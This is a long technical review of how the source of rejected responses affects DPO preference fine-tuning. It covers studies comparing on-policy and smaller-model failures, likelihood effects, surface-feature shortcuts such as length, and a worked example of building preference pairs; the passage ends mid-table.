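*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) provided much of the early support for on-policy data. In some of its experiments, the reward depended only on response length. When the reward favored very short responses, which the reference policy seldom wrote, methods that sampled often from the current student learned faster and ended up with better results. When it favored responses of average length, frequent sampling made little difference. DPO also beat imitation of good responses when the reference policy seldom wrote the highest-reward responses, and combining DPO with fresh samples worked best in those cases. In those combined runs, however, the student wrote both responses and a reward model ranked them, so the results don't show what the source of the rejected response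 contributes by itself.

Chen and colleagues tested that source more directly. They fine-tuned small student models on GPT-5-Chat's answers to chat prompts, then trained them with DPO, using GPT-5-Chat's answer as the chosen response and the student's answer from before fine-tuning as the rejected one. They also tried rejected responses from two other sources. GPT-4o scored the results on a scale where 50 means equal in quality to GPT-4o's own answers.

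| Source of the rejected responses | Qwen 2.5 3B student | Llama 3.2 3B student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The student before training | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| A model from the other family | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, made to answer badly | 47.7 | 46.9 |

The student's own answers beat the other family's by about a point. But Chen and colleagues did not try a smaller model from the same family, and they used crude methods to produce deliberately bad answers, sampling at a high temperature and cutting responses short.

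Another experiment by Chen and colleagues counts against the objection. They paused training after 100 or 200 steps, sampled new rejected responses from the partly trained student and continued with those. If rejecting the student's current answers helped, the scores should have risen, but Qwen's fell from 49.2 to 48.5 and 47.8, and Llama's from 49.1 to 48.1 and 47.4. They suggest that the student's answers had become too similar to GPT-5-Chat's to provide much contrast. They also expect their method to work less well for students of 72B or more, whose answers may sometimes match the teacher's.

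The benefit of on-policy data also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on either pairs of its own answers or pairs from other models, with the same reward model ranking both. On AlpacaEval 2, training on pairs of its own answers gave a win rate 5.7 points higher on math prompts and 7.0 points higher on coding prompts. Pairs from other models did better on creative writing, by 2.9 points, and on personal recommendations, by 3.3. Over the whole benchmark the two were nearly equal, and a half-and-half mixture beat both. The chosen and rejected responses both changed source, so the advantage in math and coding could come entirely from the chosen ones.

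*3D-Properties* (2024) compared four combinations of sources for the chosen and rejected responses on math problems. Training was most stable and most successful when the student wrote both. Pairing a dataset's correct solution with the student's own wrong answer was harmful, even though the realism objection supports this pairing.

Two other studies support mixing sources. In *AIR* (2025), training on pairs with one answer from the student and one from another model scored 1.4 points higher than training on pairs from other models alone, and 2.6 points higher than training on pairs from the student alone, with the quality gaps matched. However, either answer could be the rejected one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports that making 10% of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor.

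### Changing only the rejected responses

Cai and colleagues ran the comparison that these studies lack, changing only the source of the rejected responses while keeping each student's prompts, chosen responses, starting checkpoint and training settings the same. The students were instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each was first trained to imitate GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 coding problems, then trained with DPO on 24,248 different problems. GPT-4o wrote all the chosen programs, which passed the tests, and every rejected program failed at least one test, whichever model wrote it.

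Cai and colleagues used two versions of the student's own mistakes. One came from the fine-tuned student, which also serves as the reference policy, and the other came from the original model of the same size, as in SODA. The alternatives came from smaller models that received no further training. They call these smaller models "Base", but all of them are instruction-tuned.

The table shows the percentage of programs that passed on 5,000 new problems, averaged over four samples per problem.

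| Training | 7B student | 14B student | 32B student | 72B student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating GPT-4o | 55.6 | 60.2 | 62.9 | 65.2 |
| More imitation, on the chosen programs | 56.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| DPO, fine-tuned student's failures | 52.7 | 58.2 | 63.1 | 65.1 |
| DPO, original same-size model's failures | 54.6 | 59.6 | 63.9 | 65.9 |
| DPO, smaller models' failures | 57.4–58.5 | 61.6–62.6 | 64.7–65.5 | 66.7–67.5 |

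In all 18 pairings of a student with a smaller Qwen model, using the smaller model's failures as rejected responses beat using either version of the student's own mistakes. For the 7B and 14B students, DPO on their own mistakes was worse than stopping before DPO, so comparing the two sources partly measures the damage from training on the student's own mistakes. The student's score before DPO, in the second row, is a better baseline for deciding whether to generate rejected responses at all. The best smaller model improved on that baseline by 2.2, 1.7, 1.0 and 2.5 points, from the smallest student to the largest.

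Results on other tests are mostly similar. On a weighted average of four outside coding benchmarks, 16 of the 18 combinations beat both versions of the student's own mistakes. For math, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chosen solutions, and 11 of 14 combinations won on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The other three, all with the 72B student, were at most 0.3 points behind. Scores on the AIME competition are too noisy to rank sources. For example, the 7B student scored 22.9% with rejected solutions from the 1.5B model and 11.7% with those from the 3B model.

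To check that the source of the failures caused the difference, Cai and colleagues randomly mixed failures from Llama 3.2 1B and the original 14B Qwen model for the 14B student. The student did better as the share from Llama increased.

| Share of rejected programs from Llama 1B | Programs passed |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 59.73% |
| 25% | 61.58% |
| 50% | 62.04% |
| 75% | 62.67% |
| 100% | 63.28% |

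The first quarter produced roughly half of the gain, so a developer who wants to keep some of the student's own mistakes can still get much of the benefit. The experiment also shows that the smaller model can come from another family. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters beat the student's own mistakes in all nine coding comparisons and in eight of nine on MATH-500. In SODA, by contrast, answers from another family did worse than the student's own. The difference could come from the type of task, the size of the source model or the use of tests to confirm that every rejected answer was wrong.

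### What the smaller source saves

Cai and colleagues estimate the compute needed to generate rejected responses by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens read and written. By this measure, smaller models use between 2.0 and 108.3 times less compute than the original model of the student's size. The reduction is smallest for a 7B source with a 14B student and largest for a 0.5B source with a 72B student.

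Generating eight answers to each of the 24,248 prompts on an H100 GPU took 2.37 hours with the 14B model and 1.22 hours with the 0.5B model. The measured reduction was therefore 1.9-fold, compared with an estimate of 24.3-fold. The 7B model took only 0.84 hours. The 0.5B model was slower partly because its answers were long, averaging 467 tokens, while the other Qwen models averaged between 240 and 305. The 1.5B model was the fastest, at 0.53 hours.

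The estimate counts only the rejected programs that ended up in the dataset. A strong model has to produce more answers before one fails, so the estimate may understate the saving when the student is very capable. But at 14B the whole job takes less than three GPU-hours, and the improvement in the trained student is a stronger reason to use a smaller source model than the saved compute.

### Wrong prompts, shuffled code and gibberish

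If a smaller model's mistakes taught the student to avoid those particular mistakes, the benefit should vanish when the rejected answers no longer fit their prompts. Cai and colleagues tested this with the best smaller source for each student. They made three altered versions of the rejected programs:

- **Moved:** each program goes with a different prompt. They renamed its main function to match the new problem and checked that it failed the new tests.
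- **Shuffled:** the moved program's code tokens appear in random order, so it is no longer valid code.
- **Gibberish:** artificial text of the same length replaces the program.

| Rejected responses | 7B student | 14B student | 32B student | 72B student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (imitating the chosen programs) | 56.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| Gibberish | 57.4 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.2 |
| Shuffled | 57.9 | 61.7 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
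| Moved | 58.6 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 66.4 |
| Original | 58.5 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 67.5 |

Using gibberish as the rejected response added almost nothing, except for the 7B student. DPO suppressed gibberish more strongly than it suppressed any of the real programs, so the amount of suppression is a poor guide to how much the student learns. Programs moved to other problems kept more than half of the benefit at every size and all of it at 7B. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't require the rejected program to be a wrong solution to the same problem.

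The strangest result is that shuffled code, which contains no algorithm to learn from, still beat gibberish by 0.5 to 0.7 points. These differences are small on a test of 5,000 problems, but they appear at all four sizes. For the 14B student, Cai and colleagues also scrambled programs in a way that disrupted their meaning but kept the syntax valid. The student scored 61.8%, between its scores for shuffled and moved programs.

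They conclude that part of the benefit comes from the structure of the task domain. But shuffling also preserves the source model's vocabulary, including the variable names and functions it tends to use. The experiment can't show whether that part of the benefit comes from the domain's structure or from the student learning to avoid a smaller model's habits, some of which may have nothing to do with correctness.

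### Likelihood under the reference policy

The second step of the objection concerns how likely the student is to write the rejected text. Cai and colleagues measured this by scoring every source's failures with the fine-tuned student, which is also the DPO reference policy. The table gives the results for the 14B student. The middle column shows the average log-likelihood per token as a typical token probability.

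| Source | Log-likelihood per token | Typical token probability | Programs passed after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | −0.385 | 68% | 62.5% |
| 1.5B | −0.268 | 76% | 62.0% |
| 3B | −0.292 | 75% | 62.6% |
| 7B | −0.221 | 80% | 61.6% |
| Original 14B | −0.226 | 80% | 59.6% |
| Fine-tuned 14B student | −0.087 | 92% | 58.2% |

The student is less likely to write the smaller models' failures than its own, as the objection assumes. Small differences per token add up over a whole program. At these averages, the student would write a typical failure from the 3B model with a probability of around $10^{-37}$, and a typical failure of its own with a probability of around $10^{-9}$. It would almost never repeat either one word for word, so if "rarely writes" referred to exact text, the objection would rule out the student's own mistakes too. The objection therefore has to be about kinds of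 mistakes.

Across sources, lower likelihood went with better results at every student size, with correlations between −0.75 and −0.97. Each correlation rests on only five to eight sources, which also differ in many other ways. Cai and colleagues therefore ran a second test that kept the source fixed. They had each source write eight programs per prompt and built three datasets by favoring the less likely programs, choosing at random or favoring the more likely ones. They kept a prompt only when the three selected programs passed the same fraction of tests and differed by at most 32 tokens in length.

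| Source of the rejected programs | Less likely | Random | More likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 63.3% | 63.1% | 62.8% |
| 1.5B | 63.14% | 62.39% | 61.88% |
| 3B | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.7% |
| 7B | 62.1% | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Original 14B | 59.9% | 59.4% | 59.5% |

For all five sources, the student scored 0.5 to 1.3 points higher when trained on failures it was less likely to produce than when trained on more likely ones. This contradicts the idea that a student learns most from the mistakes it is most likely to make.

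Likelihood explains only part of the difference between sources. The student found failures from the 7B and original 14B models about equally likely, but those from the 7B model gave a score 2 points higher. In the selection test, the 7B model's more likely failures beat the 14B model's less likely ones, 61.5% to 59.9%, even though the student found the 7B model's much more likely. So a developer should choose the source first, then consider selecting failures by likelihood as a refinement.

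Measurements taken during training were no better at identifying a good source. Neither the final DPO margin nor the strength of the initial push away from the rejected responses ranked the sources correctly. A version of DPO that rebalances the updates to the two responses didn't remove the difference either. The developer still has to train a student on each candidate source and test it.

### How suppressing unlikely text changes likely text

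DPO can't lower the likelihood of a rejected response without affecting other responses, which the third step of the objection leaves out. Probabilities sum to one, so any probability the rejected response loses goes to other responses. The student also uses the same parameters for every response, so an update to one changes the likelihood of others.

The first effect is easy to calculate for a single token. Let $z_i$ be the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. One gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers $\log p_j$ changes the logits by

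$$
\Delta z_j = -\eta(1-p_j), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\, p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i .
$$

The likeliest of the other tokens gets the largest boost. Suppose there are three possible tokens and the step size is 1.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| After lowering C | 65% | 34% | 0.2% |
| After lowering A | 41% | 58% | 1% |

Lowering token C takes less than one point from C but moves about five points from B to A. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it is stronger when the rejected text is already unlikely. The effect helps a language model if the most likely continuation is right and harms it if that continuation is wrong. *Gradient-Gated DPO* treats the effect mainly as a danger and proposes weakening the push against a rejected response once that response becomes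 very unlikely. The advantage of less likely rejected responses may therefore have a limit.

Squeezing may help explain why the student's own failures worked so badly as rejected responses. They consist mostly of tokens to which the student assigns high probability, so suppressing them resembles lowering token A, which moves probability away from the model's usual choices. The 14B student's scores under greedy decoding and sampling are consistent with this explanation.

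| Rejected programs | Greedy decoding | Average of four samples | At least one of four correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (imitating the chosen programs) | 62.5% | 60.9% | 72.7% |
| Fine-tuned student's failures | 63.3% | 58.2% | 73.7% |
| 3B model's failures | 64.3% | 62.6% | 74.0% |

After DPO on its own failures, the student scored slightly above the first row under greedy decoding but 2.7 points below it under sampling. It could still find correct solutions but wrote them less consistently. Training on the 3B model's failures raised all three scores. Developers who use greedy decoding can therefore expect a smaller advantage from smaller-model failures than the main results suggest. This explanation is speculative and can't be complete, because suppressing gibberish did little even though gibberish is extremely unlikely text. The suppression probably has to occur in contexts like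 those the student encounters in use, such as the middle of a Python function.

Other studies also find that suppressing rejected responses has wider effects. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's push toward chosen responses from its push away from rejected ones. The push away from rejected responses had no clear effect on outputs similar to the training data, but it influenced dissimilar outputs later in training. Tajwar and colleagues found that when both responses in a pair lose likelihood, the lost probability moves to responses outside the dataset, which can be good or bad.

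### The two-feature example and the transfer bound

Cai and colleagues offer a theory of which rejected responses help, starting from the earlier example of a function that returns the largest number in a list. They describe each program with two numbers. The first is 1 if the program picks the maximum and −1 if it picks the minimum. The second is 1 if the program adds the stray zero and 0 otherwise, so the correct program is $(1, 0)$. DPO's first update follows the chosen program's numbers minus the rejected program's, multiplied by the initial weight of one half.

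| Rejected response | Features | First update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `min(xs)` | $(-1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| `max(0, max(xs))` | $(1, 1)$ | $(0, -0.5)$ |
| Unrelated text | $(0, 0)$ | $(0.5, 0)$ |

The crude mistake strengthens the habit of picking the maximum twice as much as unrelated text does, so it suits a student that needs to get better at picking the maximum. A student that already picks the maximum but tends to add a zero learns more from the near miss. The example shows how an unrealistic mistake can be useful, but it doesn't show that smaller models are a better source of rejected responses in general.

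The transfer bound extends this reasoning to a whole source. Take a standard source, such as gibberish, and replace its responses with those from a new source. Each replacement changes the first update, either toward better performance on the task or away from it. Let $a$ be the average size of these changes and $c$ the share of the total change that goes the wrong way. After a given amount of training, the new source's advantage $G$ satisfies

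$$
G \ge K\,a\,(1-2c) - E .
$$

$K$ is proportional to the amount of training, measured as the sum of the step sizes. $E$ allows for approximation error and grows with the square of that sum. If 30% of the change goes the wrong way, it cancels part of the other 70% and leaves 40%. At 50%, nothing remains. A source with many unhelpful responses can still be useful if the helpful ones have a large enough effect.

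The bound guarantees an improvement only when training is short enough for $E$ to stay small. It also assumes that the features stay fixed, as they would if the network changed only slightly. A developer can't calculate $a$ or $c$ directly, because that requires knowing which update would most improve the student. The bound also doesn't predict that smaller models will have better values of $a$ and $c$. Cai and colleagues used it to choose which experiments to run, and the evidence for smaller models comes from those experiments.

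### Where the objection fails and where it may still hold

The first step of the objection is correct, and the second is at least partly correct, since the student gives smaller models' failures a lower likelihood than its own. The third step fails. In code, lowering the likelihood of text that the student seldom writes improved what it did write, and the less likely failures worked better than the more likely ones. The objection is right about gibberish, which is both unlikely and irrelevant to the task, but a smaller model's failed program is still relevant.

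It is less clear how far this result extends. The preprint is dated October 1, 2026, so other researchers have had little time to repeat it. It covers only code and math, where tests can confirm that every chosen answer is right and every rejected one wrong. These tests remove inverted pairs, in which the smaller model's rejected answer is better than the chosen one. Such pairs make up perhaps a fifth of the data when model size alone determines the label.

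The chosen answers also came from a strong teacher that the student had just learned to imitate, so the student's failures probably looked much like the teacher's correct answers. This similarity may have made the failures especially poor rejected responses. They might do less harm if the chosen responses came from a model close to the student's level.

Another problem with open-ended behavior is that a smaller model may not have the fault the developer wants to remove. Suppose a student gives a correct answer and then abandons it as soon as the user objects. A 0.5B model might respond to the same objection with a confused explanation. DPO with that explanation as the rejected response and a larger model's answer as the chosen one could make the student more coherent without making it any firmer. If the larger model also gives in, training could strengthen the habit. The student's own answers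 have a clear advantage here because some of them show the fault, but someone has to identify which ones.

The evidence on open-ended tasks is mixed. SODA found that the student's own answers worked better as rejected responses for chat prompts, but it did not test answers from a smaller model in the same family. Li and Khashabi found that pairs from outside the student worked better for creative writing and recommendations, but the chosen responses in those pairs also came from outside. A direct test would repeat the design that keeps the chosen responses fixed, this time on conversations, with people checking the labels and counting how often the trained student still shows the fault.

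## When training learns the source instead of the quality

If the chosen and rejected responses come from different models or different prompts, the student can fit the pairs by recognizing which source each response came from, without learning what makes an answer good. It can rely on any trait that is more common in one source's responses, such as greater length.

In this invented pair, the user asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer.

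| | Chosen, from a large model | Rejected, from a small model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response | Great question! Yes, you can freeze it. **Cool it** within an hour. **Bag it** in portions. **Reheat it** until steaming hot. | Yes. Leave it out overnight to cool, then freeze it. |
| Opening | "Great question!" | "Yes." |
| Formatting | Three bold steps | None |
| Length | 21 words | 10 words |

The advice on cooling is the difference that matters, since rice left out overnight can cause food poisoning. But that mistake appears only in this pair, and in the next one the small model may get a tax rule wrong. If the opening, the bold text and the extra length recur in every pair, their effects on the student add up, while the lessons from individual mistakes mostly don't.

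A stock opening alone can't dominate training. If the student starts with a 1% chance of writing "Great question!", raising that to near certainty adds at most $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ to the DPO margin, which leaves the pair with a weight of 0.39 at $\beta = 0.1$. But differences in formatting and length involve many more tokens, and DPO can suppress the small model's habits without limit. Together these differences could remove most of the pair's weight before the student learns much about rice. DPO can also exaggerate a surface feature. When Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer three bold headings to two, it began writing 81.

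### How well one habit predicts the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for the strength of a shortcut. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen model's responses that have some feature, and $p_r$ the share for the rejected model. Suppose we guess that the response with the feature is the chosen one, and toss a coin when both or neither have it. If the models write independently and $p_c$ is the larger share, the guess is right with probability

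$$
p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r).
$$

For example, if the large model opens with "Great question!" in 60% of its answers and the small one in 10%, the opening predicts the label 75% of the time. Three independent habits with the same frequencies would together predict it 91% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the frequencies stay the same.

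An average over the whole dataset can hide a shortcut. Suppose the large model uses numbered steps in 90% of math answers and 10% of chat answers, while the small model uses them in 40% and 60%. With equal numbers of math and chat prompts, each model uses them half the time, so the overall rates show no difference. Within each domain, however, the feature predicts the label 75% of the time, and the student can learn a different rule for each domain because the prompt is part of its input.

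### Safety data from one model and from several

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested how the source of the responses affects safety training. They fine-tuned six student models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on general and safety data. They then built preference pairs for 10,000 safety-related prompts in several ways and trained the students on them with DPO. To test the results, they gave each student 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate how harmful the answers were. The table shows the share of answers that received the worst rating.

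| Chosen response | Rejected response | Source of the label | Average of six students | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-preferred answer from the dataset | Student's answer | Construction | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger open model's answer | Student's answer | Construction | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's answer | Student's answer | Construction | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best answer from six small models | Worst answer from the same models | Reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
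| Original dataset's preferred answer | Original dataset's other answer | People | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best answer from 11 models | Worst answer from the same models | Reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| Student's best answer | Student's worst answer | Reward model | 14% | 1–29% |

The students trained only on their own answers were the safest, and those trained to prefer GPT-4o's answers to their own were among the least safe. Wang and colleagues think the GPT-4o pairs taught style instead of safety. The training loss on these pairs fell almost to zero within the first few steps, while the loss on the self-generated pairs fell slowly. A linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's answers from the student's almost perfectly, but its scores for the student's best and worst answers overlapped. (They don't say what information the classifier received.)

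The labels are another possible cause. In the GPT-4o pairs, GPT-4o's answer was automatically labeled as chosen, without a check that it was safer than the student's. If both models refused a harmful request, the student learned nothing about refusing from that pair. In the self-generated pairs, a reward model had picked the safer answer, so the two sets differ in labeling as well as source.

A fairer comparison uses only the pairs that the reward model labeled. Using 11 models instead of one then raised the average from 14% to 22%, and the self-trained student was safer in all six cases. So mixing sources did seem to reduce safety, but by much less than the gap between 14% and 54% suggests. By a cruder measure, which looks for stock refusal phrases, pairs from the 11 models did as well as or better than self-generated pairs for every student. Such phrases are a poor measure of harm, but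 the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about the gap between 14% and 22%.

The results on general tasks are weaker than the abstract's claim that data from several models improves performance. With prompts from UltraFeedback, each student's average over five benchmarks varied by at most 2 points across methods. Training on GPT-4o pairs gave TruthfulQA scores 4 to 11 points higher than training on self-generated pairs, but MMLU scores were the same or up to 6 points lower.

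The choice of tests may explain why the source mattered so much more for safety. The general benchmarks are mostly multiple choice, so a student that had learned only GPT-4o's style could still score well. It would do badly on the safety test, which requires it to recognize a harmful request and decline.

Wang and colleagues also tried to find the shortcut. Training on the pairs with human-preferred chosen answers had left one student giving the worst-rated answer to 51% of the harmful requests. With the same pairs, the rate was 49% when they matched the average length of the chosen and rejected responses, 60% when they removed formatting artifacts, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant. Either the students used subtler clues or the labels were the main problem.

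### Length

Length is the easiest shortcut to measure. *Olmo 3* reports that the chosen responses tended to be longer in both its size-based and judge-based pairs, but for different reasons. Larger models write longer answers, while AI judges tend to prefer longer answers whichever model wrote them.

Curci and colleagues measured the difference in a related dataset, the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. They regenerated both responses with one pair of models at a time. The last column shows the average change on seven benchmarks for four student models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

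| Source of the pairs | Chosen response is longer | Median difference in characters | Students' average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many models, labeled by a judge | 55% | 64 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | +1.0 |

Olmo 3's developers used the first Qwen3 pair. On Curci and colleagues' prompts, a student could identify that pair's chosen response 81% of the time just by picking the longer one. Length is a much weaker clue in the judge-labeled pairs.

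Length doesn't fully explain the gains, though. The Gemma pairs had the largest length difference but helped more than the Qwen3 pairs, and the OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length difference but still did much worse than the judge-labeled data. Curci and colleagues used the same length-adjusted version of DPO as Geng and colleagues. This version reduces the bias toward long answers but evidently doesn't make the two kinds of data equivalent.

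Olmo 3's developers found that extra length helped on reasoning tasks, so they applied their 100-token limit only to the chat and multi-turn data. To choose the limit, they built datasets with different cutoffs and selected the best model at each length. They then weighed benchmark scores against response length and tried out the models themselves.

Such a limit makes the length difference smaller but doesn't remove the clue. If the chosen response is still longer in 80% of the remaining pairs, even by only 30 tokens, length predicts the label as often as before. To also balance which response is longer, a developer needs as many pairs in which the chosen response is shorter as pairs in which it is longer. This means discarding many pairs when the two counts are far apart. Out of 10,000 pairs in which the chosen response is longer 81% of the time, at most 3,800 would remain.

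### A classifier that sees only the surface

A developer can look for shortcuts before training by checking how well surface features predict the label. The test needs no GPU and takes four steps:

1. Measure features that shouldn't determine quality, such as length, bold text, list items, headings, emojis and the first few words.
2. Put the two responses in each pair in random order and call them $a$ and $b$.
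3. Train a small classifier to predict which one is chosen from the difference in their features.
4. Test it on prompts that it did not see in training, separately for each kind of task.

Logistic regression is enough. If $f(y)$ is the list of measurements for response $y$, the classifier learns a weight for each feature, collected in $w$, so that

$$
P(a \text{ is chosen}) = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot (f(a) - f(b))\bigr).
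$$

This has the same form as the preference probability in DPO, but it uses only surface features. An accuracy near 50% means these features reveal little about the label. If the accuracy is high, the learned weights show which features to examine, provided the developer first puts the features on a common scale.

Curci and colleagues ran a similar test on answers to GSM8K math problems, classifying single responses instead of pairs. Their 11 features excluded length but included bold text, bulleted and numbered lists, and several ways of marking the final answer. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly selected chosen response scores higher than a randomly selected rejected one, where 50% is chance. It was 83% for a pair of OLMo 2 models with almost no difference in response length and 100% for another pair. Balancing the lengths in a dataset can therefore leave many other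 clues to which responses were chosen.

High separability is a reason to investigate the data, but it doesn't prove that the data will do harm. Quality often affects surface features; a complete proof, for example, is usually longer than one that stops halfway. Cai and colleagues took all their chosen programs from GPT-4o and their rejected ones from much smaller models. A classifier could probably have separated those two sources too, but the students still improved on new coding problems.

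Separability can also be too low. If both responses are equally safe, a classifier will struggle to tell them apart, and so will a student that is supposed to learn safety from them. In Wang and colleagues' data, the safest students came from pairs with moderate separability. But their labeling methods varied along with separability, so the result doesn't give developers a target.

The training results are just as ambiguous. Curci and colleagues found that students correctly ranked a larger share of the response pairs from the same two models than of the judge-labeled pairs, a difference of about 27%, even though the judge-labeled pairs improved benchmark scores more. They call this reward hacking, assuming that the quality gap between responses is the same in both datasets. But regenerating the responses changed that gap as well, and a wider gap would also make the pairs easier to rank.

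A developer could check more directly by separating style from quality by hand. They could rewrite the bad advice about rice with bold steps and a friendly opening, and the good advice as a plain sentence. If the trained student's margin favors the bad advice, the student has learned the style. A few dozen pairs like this would be better evidence of harm than the classifier's results.

### Matching the two sources

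RLCD's rule of wording the two prompts similarly is the easiest precaution to take. The evidence for it is mostly its developers' experience, including a student model that learned to open responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry". No controlled test shows how much the similar wording helps.

Taking both models from one family should remove some differences in vocabulary and formatting, but it doesn't remove them all, since every pairing in Curci and colleagues' length table comes from one family. None of these studies directly compares same-family pairs with mixed-family ones.

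*DCRM* shows how pairing answers from two model families can go wrong. It paired answers from Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, then labeled either Gemma's answer or the one a reward model scored higher as chosen. The reward model chose Gemma's about 70% of the time, so the two datasets contained the same texts but differed in roughly 30% of the labels. For a 1B Llama 3.2 student, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 14.2% to 10.3% when Gemma's answer was always chosen and rose to 20.0% with the reward model's labels. A 7B Llama 2 student improved slightly from 12.6%, to 13.3% with Gemma's answer always chosen and 14.1% with the reward model's labels.

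The paper also used GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between each trained model's answers and the original model's. For the 1B student, 23% of these differences were improvements in a relevant quality such as helpfulness when Gemma's answer was always labeled as preferred, compared with 34% when the reward model chose the labels. The rest included irrelevant changes in style, and the student picked up habits such as Gemma's more frequent use of emojis. But some of the benefit of relabeling must come from correcting pairs in which the worse answer had been labeled as preferred, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of the shortcut alone.

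### Varying the sources

If several models write both chosen and rejected responses, no single model's habits predict the label throughout the dataset. Curci and colleagues tested this without a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and, for each prompt, drew the chosen response from a higher tier than the rejected one. Models in the middle tier therefore wrote some of the chosen responses and some of the rejected ones.

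| Average gain for the four students | All seven benchmarks | IFEval | Other six benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pair of models (average of five pairs) | +0.4 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Nine models in three tiers | +1.0 | +6.6 | +0.1 |
| Many models, labeled by a judge | +2.5 | +9.5 | +1.4 |

Using nine models helped, but the whole improvement over single pairs came from IFEval, one of the three benchmarks that determined the tiers. The pairs may have contained a clearer contrast in following instructions. The best single pair in the length table, OLMo 2 32B over 1B, also gained 1.0 point on average. Varied sources are therefore a reasonable precaution, but this experiment is weak evidence that variety caused the gain.

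The poor results for single pairs also conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, whose size-labeled pairs matched judge-labeled data. Geng and colleagues trained SFT checkpoints, while the four students here were finished chat models. But Curci and colleagues also tried an SFT checkpoint, OLMo 2 1B, which gained 4.8 points with judge-labeled data and lost 0.1 on average with single pairs. The generators and prompts also differed between the two studies, and no one has yet tested which difference matters.

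### Filtering the pairs

*DCRM* proposes keeping pairs that differ a lot in quality but little in anything else. Its score for a pair is

$$
\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1},
$$

where $r_\Delta$ is the difference in reward-model scores, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference in their log-probabilities under the reference policy. The method samples several responses to each prompt and picks the pair with the highest score.

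With five Mistral responses per prompt, choosing pairs by similarity as well as reward raised both Llama students' AlpacaEval win rates by about 2 points over pairing the responses with the highest and lowest rewards. With the Llama 2 student's own responses, it made almost no difference (22.4% either way), perhaps because they were already similar. Choosing the most similar responses without considering reward lowered that win rate to 14.8%, because it removed useful differences along with the irrelevant ones. The method therefore needs a reward model, and it will keep any shortcut that the reward model scores highly.

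*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests each pair by rewording responses without changing their meaning while a reward model is training. If the rewording changes the model's preference, the pair gets less weight. The paper reports more robust reward models, but the method would need separate testing with DPO.

Filtering can also create a shortcut if developers filter only the chosen or only the rejected responses. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) lists models that call themselves ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen among the practical problems with preference data. Olmo 3's developers removed such text only from the chosen responses in their reasoning data, so any remaining "I am Qwen" marks a response as rejected. This helps here because the student shouldn't claim to be Qwen. But if a developer deletes every apology from only the chosen responses, the student may learn never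 to apologize, even when it has made a mistake.

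## A worked case: building and checking a set of pairs

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to correct users' factual mistakes politely. If a user asks, "How far is Australia's capital, Sydney, from Melbourne?", the assistant should mention that the capital is Canberra and then answer the question. This case and its figures are invented, but results credited to a named source are real.

### Choosing the source

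The developer first tests the student on 100 questions that each contain a mistake. The student corrects 55 politely and 7 rudely, and answers the other 38 as if the mistake were true. The rejected responses should therefore accept the mistake. Using rude corrections as the rejected responses would mostly teach tone, which is rarely this student's problem.

Opposed prompts suit this goal because the developer can name the behavior. A smaller model is a better source when the goal is general quality and nobody can list the faults in advance. Here, a smaller model might correct the mistake and the larger one accept it, in which case labels based on model size would have little to do with the behavior the developer wants.

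The developer could also use the student's own failures. These are realistic by definition, but the student fails on only 38% of the questions, so 2,000 pairs would require about 5,300 questions and a way to identify the failures. The developer keeps this option as a fallback.

Whatever the source, the developer writes each question around a known mistake and records the correct fact, which makes the later checks much easier.

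### Writing the prompts

An instruction-tuned model writes both responses. Of the possible prompt designs, the developer picks two instructions that differ only at the end.

| Response | Instruction |
| --- | --- |
| Chosen | "The user's message contains a factual mistake. Reply in two or three friendly sentences that answer the question and correct the mistake." |
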